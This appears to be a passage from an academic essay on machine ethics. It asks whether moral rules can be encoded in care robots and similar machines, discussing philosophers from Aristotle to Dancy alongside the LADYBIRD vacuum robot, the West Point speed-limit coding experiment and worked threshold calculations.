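But those people did the considering when they chose which duties matter and which cases to include, and decided how far each action fulfils or violates each duty. Relying on agreed cases also leaves out those on which ethicists disagree, where reflection is most needed. And when philosophers fit a principle to their judgements, they sometimes give up a judgement because it conflicts with an otherwise convincing principle, which a program that has to reproduce the agreed answers cannot do.

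Anderson and colleagues aim to build what Moor calls an explicit ethical agent, not a full one. The Andersons do not claim that such a machine can reflect on the moral rules it follows. When competing duties are almost equally strong and time runs out, Michael Anderson would let the machine choose either. A nurse might do the same, but she could later ask whether the care home should have put her in that position.

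### The Moral Machine experiment

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used a website, the Moral Machine, to ask the general public instead of ethicists what a driverless car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. Visitors chose the lesser evil from two possible outcomes, such as the death of two passengers or of five pedestrians. Other dilemmas asked them to choose between men and women or between old people and children. Génova and colleagues report that the researchers analysed 40 million responses, in ten languages, from 233 countries and territories.

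They also explain how a machine could learn from such answers, comparing it to a program that marks school essays. Teachers judge which of two essays is better, without defining literary quality, and the program adjusts the weight it gives to spelling, readability and other features until its ranking agrees with most of their judgments. For driverless cars, the features would include age and the number of people at risk, and programmers would not need to write a rule such as "spare the children".

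Like Génova at the 2017 workshop, Génova and colleagues object to a learned code as much as to a programmed one. But they are too quick to call what the machine learns a code of rules. If "rule" is defined loosely enough to include thousands of numerical weights that nobody can put into words, it might also include what happens in a human brain. Their better point is that learning by imitation still has an objective, which is to match the people imitated as closely as possible. Human beings choose that objective, and the machine has no other measure of success.

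Their main criticism is that the approach reduces ethics to imitating a majority. The only justification for the resulting formula's decisions is that they agree with the people surveyed. If those people are biased against some group, the machine will be too, and most of us think such a bias is wrong whatever the majority prefers. Everyone would want to exclude sadists from the survey, but that requires a moral judgement before any answers are collected. Génova and colleagues ask how parents would react if schools taught children to imitate the majority.

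Even without such objections, the majority does not give clear instructions. Génova and colleagues cite an earlier study of driverless cars in which people tended to approve of cars that save the most lives, even if that means sacrificing the passengers. The same people disapproved of regulations to enforce this and would rather ride in a car that protects its passengers regardless of the harm to others, so somebody has to decide which of these preferences should count.

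The criticism applies to using the survey as a specification for cars. A legislator could study its 40 million answers to find out what the public will resent, use this in her own reflection, and still decide against the majority.

A robot can learn a custom without judging whether it is right. Suppose engineers train a nursing home robot on ten years of records of staff behavior. The staff knock before entering most rooms, but walk straight in on residents with dementia. If the robot learns this practice, it will walk in too. A tester who compares the robot with the staff will find no error, and more data of the same kind will only make the robot copy the staff more closely. To see that the practice is wrong, someone has to compare it with the reason for knocking, which also applies to residents with dementia.

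People also learn customs by imitation. A nurse who objects to this one got her idea of respect from the same society that taught her colleagues to walk in, but she can use one part of what she learned to criticise another. A machine might be able to do this too, because complaining and arguing are also social customs, and language models trained on such arguments can already criticise a rule when asked. The second premise holds for a robot that only applies its rules or copies the staff, but other machines need to be considered individually.

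## Why moral rules need interpretation and judgement

Even if the nursing home has reflected on its rules and found all of them good, the robot and the staff will meet cases that the rules leave open. This can happen in at least four ways.

Some rules contain vague terms. If a robot must call a nurse whenever a resident is in distress, the rule clearly covers a man screaming in pain. It is less clear whether it covers a woman who groans each time she gets out of her chair. The nurses could know exactly how she feels and still disagree about whether it counts as distress.

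Two rules can also conflict. The robot must answer questions truthfully and must not upset residents with dementia, and a widow asks it when her husband, who died six years ago, is coming home. An evasive answer might satisfy both rules, but only until she asks again.

In other cases the rule is clear and conflicts with nothing else in the robot's program, but there should be an exception. For example, a robot that must not open a bedroom door until someone answers its knock might get no answer and see smoke coming from under the door. The engineers can write in an exception for smoke, but only if they anticipate the situation.

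Finally, the people who wrote a rule never considered some of the cases it covers. The home ends visiting hours at eight. At nine, a grandson in Australia wants to appear on the robot's screen in his grandmother's room, and she would love to see him. If the rule's writers wanted quiet corridors, the call does no harm, but if they wanted residents settled for the night, it might. They may never have had to choose between those aims, in which case asking them what they meant would not produce an answer.

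These cases overlap, since one could call "visitor" simply vague, but they need different remedies. A sharper definition of distress would not help the robot outside the smoky room, and ranking the home's rules would not help it decide whether a face on a screen is a visitor.

### Aristotle and Kant

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that all law is universal, but that on some matters nobody can make a correct universal statement. The legislator therefore settles for what holds in most cases, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle does not blame the law or the legislator for this, because he thinks practical affairs are irregular by nature. The law needs equity (*epieikeia*) to correct it where its generality makes it fail. Whoever makes the correction should say what the legislator would have said if he had been present. Aristotle compares such a ruling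 to the lead measuring strip that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle distinguishes gaps in the law that legislators failed to notice from gaps they left knowingly. His example of the second kind is a law about wounding, which cannot list every kind and size of weapon because a lifetime would be too short. Capurro's argument relies on the first kind, since he says nobody can foresee every situation. The second kind shows that foresight would not be enough. Computers make long lists less of a problem than they were in Athens, but somebody still has to supply the right answer for each item.

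Equity differs from ethical reflection. An equitable nurse asks what the managers would have wanted, so she is still serving their purpose. If that purpose is bad, she will extend it to cases they never mentioned.

She also has to notice that a case is exceptional. Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, explains why no rulebook could give her all of this ability. He defines judgement as the ability to tell whether something falls under a rule. A second rule about how to apply the first would not replace judgement, because applying the second rule also takes judgement. If every rule needed another rule to apply it, nobody would ever finish consulting rules and act. Kant concludes that judgement is a talent that people can practise but cannot be taught. A physician or a judge may know the rules of the profession well enough to teach them and still apply them badly, either for lack of talent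 or for lack of training on examples. He calls examples the "go-cart of judgment", after the frame that helps a child learn to walk. But he also warns that examples seldom fit a rule exactly and can weaken a learner's grasp of it as a general principle.

The regress affects moral rules as much as any others, although the passage comes from Kant's theory of knowledge and is not specifically about morals. Someone who follows the rule "knock before you enter" has to recognise a door, and no further rule about doors can entirely remove the need for this kind of recognition.

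Kant's argument shows that anything that applies rules must at some point do so without consulting another rule. He thought that a natural talent makes this possible in people. The robot can do it too, at least for counting seconds. When it has to wait ten seconds after knocking, a circuit counts them without consulting a rule about how to count. So the argument does not imply that a robot cannot apply rules.

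### Following a rule without interpreting it

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a related problem about what rules mean. He imagines a pupil who has to copy a printed text in handwriting, using a table with printed letters in one column and handwritten letters in the other. We expect the pupil to read straight across, but suppose he always writes b for A, c for B, and so on. Wittgenstein thinks we should call this a way of using the table too. The pupil might even move on by one letter each time he meets another A, and Wittgenstein asks where the line is between this method and copying at random. Drawing arrows across the table would not force the pupil to copy our way, because he could read the arrows differently.

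Later in the book, Wittgenstein turns the problem into a paradox. If every action agrees with a rule under some interpretation, then no rule determines what to do. He answers that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show it in what they call following the rule or going against it in actual cases. Saul Kripke argued in 1982 that these passages contain a sceptical argument that no fact about a person settles which rule she is following. Many other readers think Wittgenstein wanted to get rid of the paradox, and his remark about grasping a rule without interpreting it seems to support them.

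That remark is a problem for anyone who defends Capurro by claiming that people interpret every rule they follow. A nurse who reads "no visitors after eight" and turns a man away at half past nine has not interpreted anything, because interpretation begins only when there is a doubt to settle. But she relies on more than the wording of the notice, since she learned how to follow such notices long before she took the job. Engineers have a similar upbringing, which may be why some instructions look obvious to them, but a robot has only as much of this background as they program or train into it.

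### The vehicle in the park

In 1958 Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. He used it to show that a rule has a core of clear cases, such as an ordinary car, and a "penumbra" of uncertain ones. Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart was answering the American legal realists, some of whom seemed to him to judge all law by the hard cases that reach appeal courts. Schauer thinks Hart almost certainly took the example from *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), a case about whether an aeroplane was a vehicle under a law against taking stolen vehicles across state lines.

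In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart calls this feature of rules their open texture. Lawyers have canons of interpretation for doubtful cases, but these are also rules stated in general terms and need interpretation, so they reduce the uncertainty without removing it.

Better language would not solve the problem. According to Hart, people who make rules in advance do not know what facts will turn up, and their own aim is partly indeterminate. Those who banned vehicles from the park decided that peace and quiet was worth the loss of cars and buses there. They did not decide whether some of that quiet should give way to children's pleasure in electric toy cars, because the question never came up. When a child arrives with one, somebody has to choose, and the choice makes the aim of the rule more definite. The home faces the same kind of choice about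 the grandson on the robot's screen.

Lawmakers can try to avoid such choices by treating some features of the plain case as necessary and sufficient for the rule to apply, whatever the consequences. Hart calls this attitude formalism and objects that it settles future questions "in the dark". Much of the encoding of rules in robots fits his description. If engineers build a robot to guard the park and define a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, the robot will turn away both the toy car and an old man in an electric wheelchair.

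Hart thought every legal system has to compromise between the certainty of fixed rules and leaving questions open until a case arises. Fixed rules work best where hardly any circumstance would change our judgement of an act, as with killing. Where circumstances vary more, the law can require "reasonable care" and let courts work out what that means. A rule can exist even if nobody can list its exceptions. We may break a promise to visit a friend if someone else is dangerously ill and needs us, but there is still a rule about keeping promises. As Hart puts it, "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." A robot maker could likewise set a fixed limit on how hard the robot may grip an arm, but let the nurse decide how long it is reasonable to let someone sleep.

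The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller doubted that wording alone could settle even the core cases. He imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller held that nobody could tell whether it counted as one under this rule without asking what the rule was for. If he was right, the robot at the gate needs to understand the purpose of the ban even when it has correctly recognised a truck.

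Schauer argues that Hart and Fuller fundamentally disagreed about how formal law should be, and that legal systems can differ in this. A robot's owners must similarly decide how formally it should apply rules. The park authority might prefer a robot that stops every truck and leaves the patriots to call the office, because it trusts the robot to recognise a truck more than to understand a rule's purpose. The robot would then make some silly decisions, but the authority could predict them.

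### Gadamer on interpretation and application

The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer held that applying a text is part of understanding it from the beginning. He rejected an older tradition of writing about interpretation that treated understanding, explaining and applying a text as three separate skills. In his view, a judge understands a statute by working out how it bears on the situation in front of her.

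In *Truth and Method* (1960), Gadamer uses Aristotle's contrast between moral knowledge and a craft to argue that we don't first possess moral knowledge and then apply it. A craftsman starts from a plan, which the object's use determines completely. If the wood is poor, he may have to leave something out, but he learns nothing from this about what he wanted to make. A judge, by contrast, may decline to apply a law in its full rigour because that would be wrong, and in doing so she finds what Gadamer calls "the better law". Ideas such as decency and courage guide us, but what they require becomes definite only in a situation where we have to act.

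Interpreting a moral rule can be hard to separate from applying it. A nurse deciding whether to turn on a bathroom camera is applying a privacy rule. While deciding, she may also realise for the first time that the rule protects residents from people with no good reason to look, rather than forbidding anyone ever to look. That is an interpretation, and she could not have reached it before her shift. Interpretation is still more general than application, but if every general ruling comes out of particular cases and the next case can change it, the two differ only in degree.

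The Italian legal theorist Emilio Betti strongly disagreed with Gadamer. He argued that if a text's meaning depends partly on the interpreter's situation, it becomes difficult to say that an interpreter has got it wrong. He also argued that a historian can find out what a repealed law meant without applying it to anyone. Gadamer thought that the historian, too, has to consider how the law bore on cases, and that she does so from her own place in history. This answers the second objection better than the first.

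Even if Gadamer is right, asking what a rule means is different from asking what to do in a particular situation, though he shows that people often answer both questions together. Capurro can accept this because he placed both interpretation and application outside ethics by design. It is harder to reconcile with a manufacturer's hope that engineers can finish interpreting the rules before the robot is used, so that the robot only has to apply the result.

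### The argument against codifiability

Some philosophers deny that moral judgement is codifiable. In their view, no one could state it completely in rules that a person or machine could follow without further judgement. If they are right, a manufacturer could not remove the need for judgement by having its engineers write longer and better rules.

John McDowell argued for this view in "Virtue and Reason" (1979). *Should we stop killer robots* (Danaher, 2015) quotes a passage in which McDowell agrees with Aristotle that generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. Even a subtle and thoughtful person who draws up a moral code will eventually meet a case in which applying it mechanically strikes her as wrong. McDowell also drew on Wittgenstein to argue that people can continue a practice in the same way without any formula that explains their agreement, so a good person's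 consistency does not prove that she is following a hidden code.

Jonathan Dancy's particularism is more radical. He holds that a consideration that favours an action in one situation may be irrelevant in another, or even count against the action. The robot usually has a reason to tell a joke if it would make the residents laugh, but not if they would be laughing at a man who has just spilled soup down his shirt. This conflicts with Ross's view that a relevant duty always counts, which the Andersons adopted for their machines.

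Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, turned these ideas into an objection to autonomous weapons. As Danaher reconstructs it, the argument runs:

1. Autonomous weapons can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

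This point supports an objection to using such weapons only if those who fight a war should be moral agents, able to appreciate moral reasons and act on them. Purves and his co-authors take this premise from just war theory.

They defend the first premise on the grounds that programmers build robots out of step-by-step instructions. They cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that no list of instructions could reproduce the tacit, intuitive knowledge behind human decisions. For the second premise, they rely on McDowell and Dancy, as well as philosophers who do believe in moral principles but think a person needs moral judgement to use them. They leave open whether judgement requires consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and one's verdicts about cases until they fit together, but they think a programmed machine could never have any of these.

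Purves and colleagues hoped to find objections that would apply to weapons but not to driverless cars. But the three numbered steps don't mention killing, so anyone who accepts them should accept the same conclusion about a care robot. The lack of judgement matters less in some care robots than in weapons, because a robot that fetches blankets could do useful work without it.

### Do people escape the regress?

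The regress is not a special problem for machines, because Kant's and Wittgenstein's arguments apply to anyone who follows a rule. If either argument proved that a robot could not exercise judgement, it would prove the same about nurses. Since nurses do exercise judgement, something must end the regress in them, and an opponent of moral machines has to explain why nothing could end it in a machine. Dreyfus tries to explain this with his point about tacit knowledge. His point works well against a care robot that has only thresholds and priorities, which are the kind of explicit instructions he had in mind, but less well against a machine that learns from examples, which is also how Kant thought people improve their judgement.

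In *Principled Ethics* (2006), Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defend moral principles against Dancy's examples, arguing that a principle can include the context. One such principle could be that other people's amusement is a reason to tell a joke unless they would be laughing at someone's humiliation. If nobody can list every exception, the principle can include a general condition that nothing else in the situation defeats the reason. They also argue that moral knowledge of particular cases would be hard to explain if no such principles were available. Someone with good judgement might then rely on principles she could not state.

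If McKeever and Ridge are right, Dancy is wrong about principles, but this hardly helps the engineers. Their robot would have to find out whether anything else in the dining room defeats the reason for telling the joke, and the proviso gives no method for doing so. Applying such a principle still takes judgement, so moral judgement is not codifiable in the strict sense. Purves and his co-authors can accept that there are true moral principles and keep their second premise.

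Onora O'Neill, a Kantian philosopher, explains how principles can be useful without settling every case. A principle rules some actions out and leaves many others open. People usually have to respect several principles at once, and practical judgement is finding an action that respects them all. When the widow asks about her husband, a good carer might say, "You're missing him. Tell me about him." This is neither a lie nor cruel. The home's two rules exclude most of what she might otherwise say, but she does not derive this reply from them.

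Henry Richardson offers a more methodical approach in "Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems" (1990). When two norms conflict, we can make one more specific by adding clauses about when, how, by whom or towards whom to act, rather than only weighing the two by intuition. Whatever satisfies the new version must also satisfy the old one, and the new version must fit with the other norms we accept. The home might specify its rule about truthful answers so that it covers questions from residents who want information. Staff would then have to judge whether a resident asking a question wants information or comfort.

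Encoding a rule is much like specifying it, and Richardson's conditions would be a fair test of whether engineers had done it well. But different encodings can meet these conditions, and in experiments, people who encode the same rule separately produce different versions. Richardson also expects people to keep revising a norm as new cases arise, but a robot's rules stay the same after delivery unless someone has the job of changing them.

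### Judging without stated rules

Danaher finds it plausible, though not certain, that moral judgement is uncodifiable. He is more sceptical of the claim that a machine would have to follow a code to exercise judgement. With machine learning, a program can infer its own principles from a large set of cases. Engineers might also one day emulate a person's brain in silicon without having to spell out the principles that person lived by. He generally distrusts claims about what artificial intelligence cannot do in principle, because they tend to turn out false.

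The argument also depends on what counts as a code. A trained neural network is in one sense a very long set of rules, a calculation that a clerk could carry out on paper without moral judgement. Suppose a network judged moral cases as well as a wise person does. If its calculation counts as a code, then moral judgement is codifiable and the second premise is false. McDowell's argument does not rule this out, because he was thinking of rules that a thoughtful person could formulate in words. If the calculation does not count as a code, then the network exercises judgement without one and the first premise is false.

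Purves and his co-authors could say that such a network would only match good judgement without having any, because it would not act for moral reasons. But that is a separate objection, which they also make. It depends on what it takes to act for a reason, which the uncodifiability of morals does not settle.

Purves and his co-authors also concede that machines might make fewer mistakes of other kinds. A weapon can get the facts wrong, misjudge what morality requires, or carry out a sound decision badly, for instance too late. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5 per cent of the time. The figures are invented, but the example shows that a machine's lack of moral judgement is not enough to settle whether it should be used. Purves and his co-authors accept that a large enough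 moral advantage could outweigh their objection.

People can also combine written principles with learning from cases. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose such a hybrid method in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, using the allocation of donated kidneys as their test case. They want the system to help people avoid ignorance, confusion and bias in their judgements, rather than replace the people who decide.

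Capurro's claim about interpretation and application therefore holds for a robot with a fixed set of rules. However carefully the engineers write the rules, someone will have to settle doubts about what they mean and notice when a case calls for an exception. The classical arguments do not prove that a human must always do this. Whether a given machine can do some of this is partly an empirical question, and testing the machine only on cases its makers had in mind would not answer it. A nursing home that relies on a machine for these judgements would also need to know who is responsible when the machine misjudges a case nobody foresaw.

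## What is decided when a rule is written into a robot

A nursing home's idea of privacy affects almost everything a care robot does, so it is hard to trace how the wording of a privacy rule shapes the robot's behaviour. Oliver Bendel, a machine ethicist at the School of Business FHNW in Switzerland, chose a narrower rule, that a robot vacuum cleaner should spare ladybirds. Bendel's *LADYBIRD* (2017) points out that ordinary robot vacuums suck up beetles and spiders along with crumbs, although many people think it wrong to kill animals, especially harmless and useful ones. He had sketched his machine in 2014 and proposed in 2017 that students build it. According to Innovation Toronto's *Moral machines*, his university has developed a prototype.

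Bendel designs LADYBIRD's behaviour as an annotated decision tree, in which each answer to a question leads either to another question or to an action. The annotations give the designer's reasons for the questions. The robot first checks whether anything is in its path. If so, it checks whether the thing is an animal and, if it is, how big. The robot has to stop for a ladybird, which would fit through the suction opening, but can carry on if the animal is a cat, which is too large.

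To build a robot that spares ladybirds, a designer has to choose that rule, define its terms, find something the sensors can measure, set a threshold, rank the rule against the robot's other goals, and set a default for unclear cases. The designer may take several of these steps without noticing.

### From the rule to the sensors

Bendel gives several reasons for choosing ladybirds. Many people like them, people in some countries consider them lucky, they eat aphids, and they crawl too slowly to escape. Each reason would support a slightly different rule. If ladybirds are spared because they eat aphids, the robot should also spare their larvae, which eat aphids but look nothing like the adults. If they are spared because people like them, the robot should probably spare butterflies but not ladybird larvae.

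Bendel also makes an exception for spiders, woodlice and flies, because some people use a vacuum cleaner to get rid of them. He admits that this contradicts the animal-friendly approach, and he calls the moral assumptions in his tree "crude and simple". If it is wrong to kill harmless animals, customers' habits don't justify excluding spiders.

The designer then has to decide what counts as a ladybird and what counts as sparing it. The robot should presumably vacuum up a dead ladybird along with the crumbs. For living ones, Bendel considers a robot that stops and tells the user, one that tries to scare the animal away, and one that collects ladybirds in a separate container so that the owner can release them. A robot with a container doesn't have to stop, but it might injure the insects, and it is debatable whether keeping a ladybird in a box until the owner gets home counts as sparing it.

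The robot also needs measurable signs that an object is a ladybird. Bendel proposes colour sensors to detect red or yellowish objects, pattern recognition to measure the size and spacing of the spots, and image recognition to identify the whole animal. He wants to combine them because a piece of pizza can also be red and spotted. Each method relies on a proxy for being a ladybird, and each proxy fails in a different way. Some ladybirds are black with red spots, for example, so a colour sensor could miss them. Bendel also mentions motion sensors, but ladybirds often play dead when disturbed, so a robot relying on movement could mistake one for dirt just after bumping into it.

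Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, describe this as a general problem with explicit rules. A robot's sensors produce continuous values, its rules need discrete statements such as "this is an animal", and there are many ways to convert one into the other. They conclude that engineers can implement a general guideline, or even a single term, only in a reduced form that preferably has one clear interpretation, if at all.

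In the earlier paper *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines*, Bendel asks that every question in a tree be unambiguous and that the machine be able to answer it with the available technology. This is sensible engineering, but it also affects which moral considerations get into the tree. Under this requirement, a tree can include "Is it longer than two centimetres?" but not "Can it suffer?", even though concern about suffering may be why someone wanted the rule.

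The same paper's main example, a car that brakes for animals, shows more clearly how a rule is ranked against other goals. Bendel leaves out choices between human victims, for which Germany has since adopted rules. The car brakes for any human being, avoids larger animals and takes special care with rare species. It does not brake for insects or molluscs because, Bendel explains, this would be uneconomical and might bring the car to a standstill in the warmer months. Hardly anyone would object, but it means that a vacuum cleaner would stop for a beetle that the car would run over, so the beetle's rank depends on the effects of stopping as well as on the beetle itself.

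### How certain the robot has to be

Bendel lists uncertain measurements among the weaknesses of his method. His decision tree has branches only for "yes" and "no", whereas image recognition software usually gives a degree of confidence. If the software gives a 10 per cent probability that a speck is a ladybird, somebody must already have decided whether that is enough to make the robot stop.

A small calculation with invented figures illustrates the choice. Suppose a needless stop costs C and killing a ladybird costs H, and the other two outcomes, stopping for a real ladybird and sucking up a real crumb, cost nothing. If p is the probability that the object is a ladybird, stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and carrying on has an expected cost of pH. The robot should therefore stop when

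pH > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C/(C + H).

One manufacturer considers a dead ladybird 19 times as bad as a needless stop. With H = 19C, its threshold is 1/20, or 0.05. Another considers it four times as bad, so H = 4C and the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. Each robot then meets 100 small objects, each with a 0.1 probability of being a ladybird. The first robot stops for all of them, and on average 90 of those stops are needless. The second stops for none and kills ten ladybirds on average.

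Both robots have the same sensors and rule, neither has malfunctioned, and each acted correctly by its own manufacturer's valuation. For the second manufacturer, ten dead ladybirds are a loss of 40C, which is less than the 90C that would have been lost to needless stops. For the first, they would have been a loss of 190C, which is more. Better sensors would make the disagreement matter less, because software that was nearly always certain would give few objects a probability between 0.05 and 0.2, but they would not show which manufacturer values ladybirds correctly.

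An engineer can choose a value for H without thinking about it, because any threshold t treats a dead ladybird as (1 − t)/t times as bad as a needless stop. If she leaves the threshold at 0.5 because that seems neutral, she is treating the two as equally bad.

The calculation depends on interpretation as well. It assumes that stopping for a real ladybird is no inconvenience, but the owner may have to get up and carry the insect outside. If C applies to every stop, needless or not, the threshold becomes C/H, which for the second manufacturer is 0.25 instead of 0.2. The robot would then vacuum up an object that has a 0.22 probability of being a ladybird. Someone might also object that no number of needless stops can outweigh a death. In that case the threshold falls to zero, and the robot has to stop for every crumb it can't rule out as a ladybird.

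The software's probability estimate will also be unreliable in some conditions, such as under the sofa or when the lens is dusty. If the robot stops whenever this happens, the floor under the sofa stays dirty, but if it carries on, the rule has no effect there. Either could be a reasonable default, and people who agree entirely on how ladybirds should be treated might still choose differently.

Bendel thinks the owner's own morality is enough for such choices in the house and garden. He rejects the claim that moral machines must wait for a global ethics, since customers can buy the version they prefer, much as they buy fair trade products. The manufacturer could give the owner a dial and ask how many needless stops she would accept to save one ladybird. This works well for a dispute about how often a vacuum cleaner should interrupt its work, but less well for anyone who thinks the ladybird's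 life matters whatever the owner prefers. Most owners will probably never touch the dial, so the factory setting remains important. Fisher, List and colleagues, in *Engineering Moral Machines*, warn that a manufacturer that implements one moral code may implicitly impose one culture's morality on another.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A speed limit is less vague than the rule in the ladybird example, because it is already a number. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti presented an experiment on encoding one, under the title "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?" Hartzog was a law professor at Samford University in Alabama, and the others taught at West Point, the US military academy.

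The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* describes an experiment in which four academics recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and gave the data to 52 programmers. Each wrote a program alone to count speeding violations and issue mock tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point and had two weeks. One group had to implement "the letter of the law". A second also received a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked, and a third received the same specification along with a spoken explanation.

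The programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Much depended on what counted as one offence. Suppose a car drives two miles an hour over the limit for three minutes and the sensor takes a reading every second. A program that treats each reading as an offence will issue 180 tickets, while one that treats the whole stretch as a single offence will issue one. A program that allows a tolerance of five miles an hour, as many police officers do, will issue none. A police officer with a speed gun rarely has to decide what counts as one offence, because she takes one reading and stops the car.

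The recording also showed that the car exceeded the limit on hilly roads even with cruise control set to the limit. A programmer who allows no tolerance is therefore punishing drivers for something they can't fully control. The law may require that, but the posted speed limit alone doesn't determine whether it does.

The experiment is limited as evidence because the students had no legal training and some of the spread between programs must come from the different instructions given to the three groups. Shay and her colleagues thought that a good specification and rigorous testing could reduce the spread. But the people who write the specification then have to decide how many readings make an offence, so they, rather than the programmers, interpret the rule. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports the conclusion that someone with actual rule-making authority needs to decide details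 of this kind, and that governments should be careful about outsourcing the coding.

The students seem to have sensed that something was wrong with their programs. When the researchers asked whether they would want to drive on roads where their own code issued the tickets, they said no, though one would have agreed if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), a later article by the same four authors, explains part of the difficulty. Lawmakers wrote many laws on the unstated assumption that the police would miss most violations and forgive some others. A program that enforces the wording every time makes the law more severe, even if it gets every fact right. Designers sometimes put a little leniency back. Red-light cameras, for example, often have a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, which few people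 learn about. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about one and a half to three metres in that time.

### Lawyers and traffic rules

Lawyers might encode a law more consistently than cadets. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt and colleagues (2023) asked several legally trained participants to turn the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act into executable code over two weeks. The researchers then checked the code, both manually and automatically, against the conventions of the programming language, which made the participants' versions significantly more similar.

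The participants still had trouble interpreting the provisions, because some sentences were ambiguous in structure and some provisions depended on other parts of the Act or on other texts. A rule that a nursing home door should open for "residents and visitors with a badge" has the same structural ambiguity. It could mean that everyone needs a badge or that only visitors do, and code for either reading would pass a technical check. Witt and colleagues concluded that encoded laws need a legal evaluation as well as a technical one. Agreement between coders isn't enough either, since five lawyers can make the same mistake.

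They had a practical reason to worry about this. In Australia, an automated welfare scheme known as Robodebt had produced thousands of erroneous debts, which led to a class action settlement worth more than 1.8 billion dollars. The scheme estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their income over the year. The average is close to the actual earnings of someone with steady wages, but badly wrong for a student who worked only in the summer.

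For robots, traffic rules are a closer case than copyright. Bendel's car looks for objects less than 40 metres ahead, and he notes that a formula should replace this figure because it may be too short at high speeds and too long at low ones. But a formula also requires decisions. German law says that drivers must, as a rule, keep far enough behind the car in front to be able to stop if it suddenly brakes. If both cars travel at speed v, an encoder could write the minimum distance for an automated car as

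d = vt + v²/(2a) − v²/(2b),

where t is the time before the automated car begins to brake, a is how hard it can brake, and b is how hard the car in front can brake.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), and the one behind responds after half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the car in front brakes equally hard, the minimum distance between them is 15 metres. If it can brake at 10 metres per second squared, the minimum is about 26 metres. If it hits an obstacle and stops dead, it has no braking distance and the minimum is about 71 metres. The phrase "suddenly brakes" does not seem to include hitting an obstacle, though the purpose of the rule, avoiding a collision, might. Other drivers will also move into a gap of 71 metres.

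The words "as a rule" are also hard to encode. When another driver cuts in, the automated car is suddenly too close, and braking hard to restore the distance at once would be dangerous. The encoder therefore has to decide how many seconds the car gets to fall back. If a language model drafted the formula, the draft would still contain some value for b and some number of seconds, and a person who accepted it unread would not know what they were.

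### What this means for Capurro's claim

Engineers have to interpret a rule such as "spare ladybirds" or "keep your distance" before they can install it in a robot. The evidence from speed limits, copyright and welfare supports this, and it counts against reading Capurro's sentence to mean that engineers leave all the interpreting to others. Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos, who study how to turn the European data protection regulation into logical formulas, observe that such modelling may involve "some anticipation of legal interpretation". Engineers likewise interpret the rule once, before any cases arise, and the robot uses that interpretation in all of them.

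In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) survey 48 machines with some ethical theory built in. They warn that computer scientists who consult no philosopher may implement a faulty interpretation of the theory. Philosophers working alone, however, may produce theories too abstract to implement.

Legislators interpret in advance too, but when one of their definitions gives an absurd result, a judge can go back to the rest of the statute. In LADYBIRD, encoding replaces the words "spare ladybirds" with an image classifier and a threshold of, say, 0.05. If the robot stops in front of every raisin, its owner can see that something has gone wrong because she still knows what the rule was meant to do. The robot is applying the threshold correctly and has nothing else to check the result against. A robot that keeps its rules in ordinary language could at least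 refer back to the original wording.

Capurro's claim needs a small correction, because ethics by design in the rule sense includes whatever interpretation people can do beforehand. The rest has to be done later because rules have an open texture. Capurro makes people responsible for interpreting built-in rules, and part of that responsibility therefore falls on the engineers, who can't say they merely carried out a rule somebody else had chosen.

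### Explicit, documented and testable choices

Defenders of built-in rules can accept all this and argue that it counts in their favour, because a critic can find the threshold in the program's code. People interpret rules even when no machine is involved, and they seldom record how. A police officer who ignores drivers going less than seven miles an hour over the limit is applying a threshold, but drivers cannot look it up, and the officer on the next shift may use a different one.

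The Swiss philosopher Johan Rochel and the science journalist Manuela Lenzen take opposing positions in a pair of short essays. Rochel argues that ethics does not have to be brought into technology from outside, because design teams already make many ethical choices. He wants teams to spell out these choices and to make a robot's behaviour explainable and predictable on the basis of "justifiable and documented rule choices". Lenzen replies that morals are too complex for rules and that algorithms carry out instructions literally. She compares them to the gods who granted King Midas's wish that everything he touched should turn to gold, which meant that his food did too. Documentation would not prevent the first such mistake, but it might help the next person by showing exactly what was asked for.

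Explicit rules also make formal verification possible, in which engineers prove mathematically that a system has a certain property. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes one technique, model checking. Engineers build a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, and software checks whether the changes the system's actions can cause meet the chosen criteria. For LADYBIRD, the model might include the classifier's reading, the robot's position and the state of the motor. The software would search for any sequence of events that leaves the suction running over an object with a reading above 0.05. If there is one, the engineers can see how it happens and fix the program. If there is none, they have a proof covering every case in the model, which they could not get from physical tests, even with a thousand beads.

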